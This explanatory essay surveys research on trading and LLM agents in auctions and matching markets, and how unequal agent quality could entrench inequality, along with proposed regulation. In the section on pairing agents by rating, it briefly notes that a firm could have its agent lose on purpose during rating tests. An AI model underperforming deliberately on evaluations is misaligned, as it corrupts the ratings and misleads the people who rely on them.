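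The computer scientist Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that random traders' prices don't always come this close to the competitive price. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government that Cliff co-wrote, explains that Gode and Sunder's supply and demand curves happened to put the average random price near the competitive one. With other common curves, prices miss the competitive price and efficiency falls.

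The ban on loss-making trades also accounts for much of the result, but an ordinary exchange can't enforce it because it has no record of what a bicycle is worth to each buyer. Traders have to avoid those trades themselves, and some LLM agents in the Yale tournament didn't.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, still holds that traders' intelligence barely affects some market outcomes but does affect others. Individual profit is among the outcomes it affects. According to Foresight, random and human traders reached similar efficiency, but their profits deviated by different amounts from what each trader would have earned at the competitive price.

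### Full efficiency and unequal profits

In the bicycle market, any price between 65 and 75 leads to the same two sales, a total gain of 70 and 100% efficiency. The buyers get 71% of that gain at a price of 65 and 43% at 75.

Prices outside that range also reduce the total gain only slightly. *The Competitive Market Paradox* (Gjerstad, 2006) gives an example with many traders in which buyers and sellers would gain equally at the competitive price. A lower price reduces the total gain by only 1%, but buyers now gain 13 for every 9 that sellers gain. These figures imply that buyers gain 17% more than at the competitive price and sellers gain 19% less. The total falls so little because the lost trades hardly benefited anyone, while the split changes more because the lower price shifts gains from seller to buyer in every remaining trade.

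Gjerstad also ran 58 sessions with people, programs or both. Average efficiency was 99.5%, yet one side often earned much more than the other, mainly because the two sides made new offers at different rates. In a continuous double auction, a new ask has to undercut the last one, so sellers who make offers more often than buyers also concede more often. When Gjerstad varied the pace of the automated traders, the slower side did better.

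This doesn't necessarily contradict the pricing studies, where the fastest retailer earned the most. That retailer used its speed to respond to rivals' prices, whereas these traders used theirs to make concessions, even though an agent that can reply in milliseconds can choose to wait.

### Programs against programs, and against people

Many early researchers tested one kind of trading program at a time, but a market with several kinds can work quite differently. A simple program now known as Kaplan's Sniper won a tournament at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s. It waited while other traders moved their prices closer together, then took the deal when the spread was small or time was running out. Its profit depends on other traders finding a price, so if every trader uses this strategy, nothing happens until the market is about to close.

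Researchers at IBM later compared programs by giving each trader a twin with the same limit but a different program. They favored a modified version of GD, which Gjerstad had helped design. GD estimates from recent offers how likely the other side is to accept each price, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. It beat Cliff's simpler ZIP, which adjusts a profit margin as the market moves. But Foresight cites a later replication in which the difference was small and ZIP came out ahead in a six-way contest. A ranking of trading programs therefore depends on the mix of opponents and details of the code.

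*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which the IBM team had people and programs trade in the same market. The programs consistently gained more than the people. According to Foresight's figures for the six experiments, people earned on average 87.6% of what they would have earned at the competitive price, and the programs earned 102.6%. Total earnings were below the possible maximum, and people lost more than that shortfall because the programs earned more than they would have at the competitive price.

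A decade later, De Luca and Cliff tested a newer program in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, and it also beat people. Speed probably explains part of these victories. When the Foresight team released orders gradually instead of all at once, the programs' advantage was less clear.

Market efficiency can also depend on whether people know they are trading with machines. Foresight describes 18 sessions by Grossklags and Schmidt in which markets with added programs were less efficient than purely human ones when the people didn't know about the programs, and more efficient when they did.

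### Language models in a double auction

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. It has 11 buyers and 11 sellers with price limits from $0.75 to $3.25, and each can trade once per round. At the competitive price of $2.00, six pairs trade. The table gives averages over five rounds, with ten runs per model.

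| Traders | Trades per round | Price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | $1.96 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | $2.18 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | $2.23 | 87% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5.6 | $1.95 | Not given |

GPT-5.4 agents traded at an average price close to the competitive one but missed half of the trades. They kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted the other side's price until the spread had almost closed. A round allowed 300 turns, about 14 per trader, and often ended before that happened. Random bidders avoid this problem because they don't hold out for the last cent. More turns would probably have produced more trades, although Struski and colleagues argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback.

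GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but its buyers and sellers behaved differently. More than 90% of the sellers' price cuts were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' increases were over 25 cents. The buyers, who conceded in bigger steps, paid more than the competitive price. Since the market was symmetric, the difference must come from how the model behaves in each role.

These results also make cartels harder to detect, because agents that aren't colluding can produce both high prices and repeated one-cent cuts. Struski and colleagues note that Agrawal and colleagues (2025) treated these patterns as signs of collusion in an earlier study of LLM agents in double auctions.

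In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents and their limits fixed and changed only the trading rule. Four buyers and four sellers traded for five periods. The table shows efficiency in percent.

| Rule | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
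| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Random pairs | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The call market did best overall, but Claude did better in the continuous auction, where Gemini did worst. A platform would therefore have to test its rule with the models its customers use.

Part of the gap between the call market and the random pairs comes from the random pairing itself. With these limits, random pairs could realize only about 84% of the possible gain on average, even if every worthwhile deal went through. Gemini came close to that 84%. The two agents in each pair also made just one proposal each, at the same time, so agents that could talk for longer would probably do better.

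The rule also changed who gained. Buyers got 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices got the smaller share both times, the opposite of what happened when one GPT-5.1 agent made a final offer to another. In this market, the four agents on the posting side had to compete for trading partners.

### Honest reports and stable matches

The buyer who bid 70 instead of 80 gained by understating its limit. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Under such a rule, an agent has no reason to study its rivals, and a clever agent has no advantage over a simple one.

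In a second-price auction, bidders cannot gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Suppose Ann values a bicycle at 100 and Bob values it at 80. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so if both bid their true values, Ann wins and pays 80. If she bid 90 instead, she would still pay 80, and if she bid 75, she would lose the bicycle. If Bob bid 105, he would win but pay 100 for something he values at 80.

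Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this type 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact valuation every time, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The right bidder won in every trial, so the inexact bids did not reduce efficiency.

Some markets, such as those for school places or jobs with fixed pay, can't use prices to decide who gets what. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla are applying to firms X, Y and Z, which have one job each. Ann and Bob both want X most, and X prefers Ann. Bob's second choice is Y. Carla wants Y most, but Y prefers Bob to her.

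Under the Boston mechanism, firms make final decisions on first choices before considering anyone's second choice. X hires Ann, Y hires Carla, and Bob is left with Z. This result is unstable because Bob and Y would both rather have each other and could make a private deal. A match is stable if no such pair exists and nobody would rather stay unmatched. Bob could also have got the job at Y by pretending it was his first choice, so the rule isn't strategy-proof.

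Under deferred acceptance, firms hold applications provisionally. When X rejects Bob, he applies to Y, which drops Carla to take him, and Carla goes to Z. Bob gets the job he would have got by lying, and no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their own matches.

### Five matching rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested these and three other rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents proposed to five others, and all of them knew everyone's preferences, which made it easier to find a lie that would get them a better match. The table shows what each rule guarantees if the proposers are honest. "Efficient" here means no other set of matches would help one proposer without hurting another.

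| Rule | How it works | Stable | Efficient | Strategy-proof for proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Receivers hold the best application so far | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Removes applications that block others in vain, then reruns | Weaker form | Yes | Weaker form |
| Boston | Receivers accept at once, first choices first | No | Yes | No |
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers choose in random order | No | Yes, once the order is set | Yes |
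| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade their priority at one receiver for a place at another | No | Yes | Yes |

The researchers compared the matching rules with free negotiation, in which agents talked for up to 30 rounds. Deferred acceptance gave stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When a program paired the negotiators at random, their results were never stable in more than 60% of trials. When negotiators chose their own partners, the rate was mostly below 70%, but it reached 99% or 100% in a few settings with easy preferences. Random serial dictatorship was efficient at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for randomly paired negotiators.

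The agents reported their true preferences more often than people had in an earlier experiment. Under deferred acceptance, they did so 95% of the time in the markets where about 55% of people had. For the efficiency-adjusted version, the figures were 87% and about 70%. The agents often lied under the Boston rule, and lying often got them a better match, whereas it frequently backfired under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

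Top trading cycles should also have produced honest reports, but Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time. Gemini was more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which doesn't fully reward honesty, while GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles. GPT-5.2 also lied more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same.

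Some agents named the rule they faced and its best strategy, even though the prompt had mentioned neither. Their honesty may therefore depend partly on these well-known rules appearing in their training data, and they may be less honest under a rule that a marketplace has invented.

### Choosing an agent is also a game

Even under a good trading rule, people choose which agent to send. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game of its own in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their example, two firms negotiate a contract through agents. Each can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one, and firm 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool raises the total surplus but also gives firm 2 more bargaining power. Each cell shows firm 1's payoff and then firm 2's, after costs.

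| Firm 2's choice | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong + tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap + tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 does better with the cheap model whatever firm 2 chooses, and firm 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each. Both would gain if they used strong models without the tool, though firm 1 would gain only 0.01.

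Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator, such as the platform, could change the outcome in several ways:

- It could restrict the choices. If it bans the tool, both firms choose the cheap model and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.
- It could pay for some choices or charge for others. Sometimes the promise of a payment is enough, because it changes what people choose and the payment never comes due.
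- It could recommend a combination. If two firms need a common message format but prefer different ones, a coin toss by the mediator gives each an equal chance of getting its favorite.
- It could decide what to reveal, for example about what users want, so that firms design their agents accordingly.

The ban lowers firm 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, so firm 2 would oppose it unless firm 1 shared some of its gain of 0.72.

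The numbers in this example are invented, but Madmon and Tennenholtz also used average results from bargaining between 13 older language models. Allowing only Gemini models, except for one outdated version, raised the combined payoff by about 11%. With the outdated version included, the firms could get stuck with a worse result than under free choice. Recommendations backed by vouchers raised the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about a third of that increase. A platform that sells its own models would profit from restricting customers to them, whether or not the restriction helped the customers.

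### When agents can't follow, won't tell or don't join

A rule helps only if agents can follow it, and even then they may trade poorly. GPT-5.4 obeyed every rule of the auction but wasted nearly half of the possible gain by moving in one-cent steps. Software can catch outright mistakes, and Albayaydh and Zhao propose a program that checks each message against the rules before the other agent receives it. With structured rules, the success rate in their two-party negotiations rose to 100%, from about 97% with one model and 93% with the other. But when three agents had to divide goods fairly, only 4.2% of attempts produced a usable result.

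Agents also have to tell the operator what their principals want. In the second-price auction, Ann can safely bid 100 only if she trusts the operator. An operator who sees her bid and earns a commission on the price could invent a rival bid of 99 and take nearly all her gain. Sealed bids hide her limit from the other traders but not from the operator. Hiding it from traders matters because agents in *Who Should Know What?* lost trades when they knew one another's exact limits.

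Finally, a skilled agent may do better by trading outside the auction. In the market with three buyers and three sellers, the owner with a cost of 60 gains 10 from the auction, but would gain 35 if their agent persuaded the buyer who would pay up to 100 to pay 95 privately. The buyer's agent should refuse, since the same bicycle costs 70 in the auction, but it has to check that price first. If it doesn't check and accepts the offer, the remaining four people still trade one bicycle for a gain of 30, and the total gain is still 70. An operator who tracked only efficiency would not notice that the buyer had paid 25 too much.

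## From better deals to lasting inequality

If the bicycle's owner gets 75 instead of 80 because the buyer has a better agent, the owner loses 5 once. Such losses create a lasting gap only if they keep falling on the same people. If sellers are at a disadvantage, people who both buy and sell recover part of their losses when they buy, but a weaker agent can hurt them in both roles. In Project Deal, people with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less. Households rarely sell to the firms they buy from, so any advantage for sellers in those deals keeps going to the firms. The gap can then grow if the winners spend their gains on even better agents.

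### Access, quality and number

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean gaps in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to agents, or have agents that differ in quality and number. The paper presents a framework for studying these gaps and contains no new measurements.

People have access to an agent only if they can buy it at a price they can afford, it works in their language, and they know how to use it. An agent's quality includes its reasoning, speed, reliability, connections to other systems and temperament. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and connections to matter most, since an agent that can't connect to a shop or a bank can only give advice. They also suggest that an aggressive temperament can help in negotiation, though ruthless agents gained very little in Project Swap.

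The number of agents probably matters more to firms than to shoppers. A firm with a thousand agents can negotiate a thousand deals at once, but a shopper looking for one bicycle gains little after the first ten or so inquiries.

Agents bargain directly against one another, so a better agent can get its user a better deal by leaving the person on the other side with a worse one. Earlier technologies also spread unevenly, but one person's faster laptop doesn't usually make anyone else's laptop worse.

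Sharp and colleagues describe some forces that widen inequality and others that narrow it. Companies charge more for stronger models and for large numbers of agents. Big firms can use their own data to improve their agents, attract more customers and collect more data. But the cost of running a given model keeps falling, and companies offer cheap basic agents to win users. Agents that take instructions in plain language also require less technical skill, although the car experiment showed that people still differ greatly in how well they instruct them. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have basic agents, but they expect inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

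### What a 2% edge is worth

Simple arithmetic, using assumed figures rather than estimates, shows where a small advantage could matter. A better agent gets prices that are 2% better. A household spends $5,000 a year on things with negotiable prices, such as repairs and used goods, and pays $20 more per month for the better agent. A firm makes 10,000 sales of $2,000 each and pays an extra $1 in computing costs per sale.

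| Who has the better agent | Negotiable deals per year | Gain from the 2% edge | Extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household in an ordinary year | $5,000 | $100 | $240 | −$140 |
| Household that also buys a $30,000 car | $35,000 | $700 | $240 | $460 |
| Firm | $20 million | $400,000 | $10,000 | $390,000 |

To break even, the household would have to spend $12,000 a year on negotiable purchases, or get an edge of 4.8% on the $5,000 it does spend. Larger edges are possible. In Project Deal, the stronger model's advantage as a seller was about 13% of the average price, although the goods were used and had no well-known prices. The household could also pay $20 for the better agent only in the month when it buys the car, and save $600. So cost alone shouldn't keep many people from using a good agent for their largest purchases.

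If the firm normally keeps 5% of its sales as profit, the better agent raises its yearly profit from $1 million to $1.39 million, while each customer pays only $40 more. A customer could avoid that by renting a better agent for $20, but they would first have to realize that their own was weaker, and people may not notice when they get worse deals.

Reinvestment increases the firm's advantage over time. If the firm starts with $10 million in capital and reinvests all its profit, it will have about $36.7 million after ten years at a 13.9% annual return, compared with $25.9 million at 10%. A household that loses $100 a year it could have invested at 5% will be about $3,300 behind after twenty years. The firm's figure is close to a worst case for inequality, because rivals can buy the same agent and compete away the extra profit. An advantage that rivals can't copy, such as one based on private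 data, is more likely to last.

### People who don't bargain now

The calculation compares two agents, but many people now bargain badly or not at all. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), notes that finding deals and switching providers is hardest for households with little time or confidence. An agent could do both for them continuously. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that brokers, lawyers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy.

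Some agents can therefore get better deals than others even as the gap between the people using them shrinks. Suppose that, bargaining for themselves, a confident haggler gets 6% off and a shy person pays full price. If the haggler then buys a premium agent that gets 8% off and the shy person uses a free one that gets 6%, the difference between their discounts falls from 6 percentage points to 2.

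Many goods also have fixed prices. Even a skilled agent can't bargain down the price of milk at a supermarket, so it can save money only by choosing another shop or product. Basic agents may be nearly as good as expensive ones at these simple comparisons.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for agents, arguing that they lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets help determine how people organize business. When those costs fall, people make trades that weren't worth the trouble before.

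The bicycle example shows how this could help even someone with a weak agent. If messages, haggling and waiting cost each side 22 in time, neither will bother to trade for a gain of 20. If agents cut that cost to 1 each, both sides gain from trading, though very unevenly: a buyer whose weak agent pays 95 ends up 4 better off than without a deal, and the owner ends up 34 better off.

Agents may also get cheaper, unlike human experts. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the best human negotiators are scarce and can charge high fees, whereas anyone with the software can copy it at almost no cost. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, people with more at stake may pay for more of it. How much more they buy depends on how quickly the benefit of extra computing power levels off.

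Shahidi and colleagues have several reservations about the benefits of AI agents, and they leave open whether agents will make people better off overall. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers may respond to better shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. An agent that knows its user's tastes well may also reveal enough about them for a seller to charge that user more. Many economists once expected the internet to remove price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

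### A baseline agent for everyone

One proposed remedy is universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful. Sharp and colleagues connect it to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people need whatever else they want from life. A government could run a public agent or subsidize private ones.

In the haggling example, the shy person's free agent saves $300 a year on $5,000 of spending, and upgrading to the premium agent would save another $100. So a baseline agent could provide most of the benefit without making agents equal. The main objection is that a single government-backed provider could lock people in and weaken competition, as Sharp and colleagues warn, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services.

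A baseline agent is also of little use if shops refuse to deal with it. Pattison and colleagues argue that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. Platforms object to the cost, and some told the researchers that agents can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would for the same request.

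US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. It would make large platforms admit registered agents on the same terms as their users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is pending in a Senate committee. An earlier discussion draft, the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers only platforms with more than 50 million US customers and lets them charge reasonable fees for heavy use. Those fees could discourage floods of messages, but people who can pay could still run more agents.

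Courts have also begun to rule on access. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. On the evidence before it, the court held that, under the federal anti-hacking law, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. That protects users and agent makers from one kind of lawsuit, but doesn't require shops to let agents in.

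### Pairing agents of similar strength

Chess tournaments often match players by rating, and a marketplace could do the same with agents. It would need credentials that show how capable each agent is. The credentials that Shahidi and colleagues discuss are instead meant to show whom an agent acts for and whether that person has a good reputation. The AI AGENT Act would let independent bodies certify that agents meet their duties to users, but it wouldn't match agents by bargaining skill.

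The main objection to pairing is that it could prevent the best trades. If the buyer who values the bicycle at 100 has a weak agent and the owner has a strong one, the marketplace would send the buyer elsewhere. The owner might then sell to someone who values the bicycle less, which would shrink the total gain. Pairing also can't help a household avoid a strong agent if the only local supplier uses one.

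Ratings would also be hard to keep accurate. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the same flagship model was the best buyer and the worst seller, so a single rating would have been inaccurate for at least one role. A firm could also get easier opponents by having its agent lose on purpose during the rating tests. An auction, or a mediator that limits which agents people may use, would avoid some of these problems.

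### Disclosing quality and loyalty

MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that people who are happy with a price can't tell whether their agent found the best offer or whether a seller paid to influence the agent. British consumer law already covers some of this. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A deal-comparison agent should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

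On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed stricter rules in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which is not yet law. William Fry explains that consumers would choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had chosen to confirm none. Lawyers cited in CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* say it is unclear whether a commission paid only after a completed sale would count as such a payment.

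This rule could have an awkward effect on inequality. Shahidi and colleagues expect that advertising may fund free agents. Paying subscribers could then let their agents buy on their own, while people with free agents would have to approve each sponsored purchase. The confirmations would protect people from bad deals only if people read them.

The American bill would go beyond disclosure by forbidding agents to benefit at their users' expense, a protection users couldn't waive. But even completely loyal agents can differ in strength, and a weak one can still pay 95 for the bicycle. The European proposal would limit personalized prices only when they are likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

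The European proposal leaves the question of who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction to national contract law, and the American bill doesn't address it. Such mistakes could hurt poorer users most, since they have less money to absorb a loss. Sharp and colleagues also expect people with fewer alternatives to depend more on their agents.

An agent's quality is harder to disclose than its funding. A provider could publish a negotiation score, but that score depends on the opponent and the task, and providers may train their agents to do well on the test.

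### Auditing the results

Regulators could instead check what prices people get. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level, how far free agents lag behind premium ones on standard tests, and how agents of different strength perform against each other.

Prices alone don't show who gained most, since a seller who accepts a low price may have a weak agent or may be in a hurry. An auditor could avoid this problem by sending test customers with identical instructions and budgets to the same sellers, and changing only the customers' agents. The auditor could then measure the price gap between agents directly, but would have to repeat the test whenever a provider updated its model.

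Regulators may also not know what to do about a gap. Sharp and colleagues warn that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up over many deals without any single clear wrong. For example, an audit might find that customers with free agents pay $40 more on a $2,000 purchase, even though no seller lied and every agent followed its instructions.
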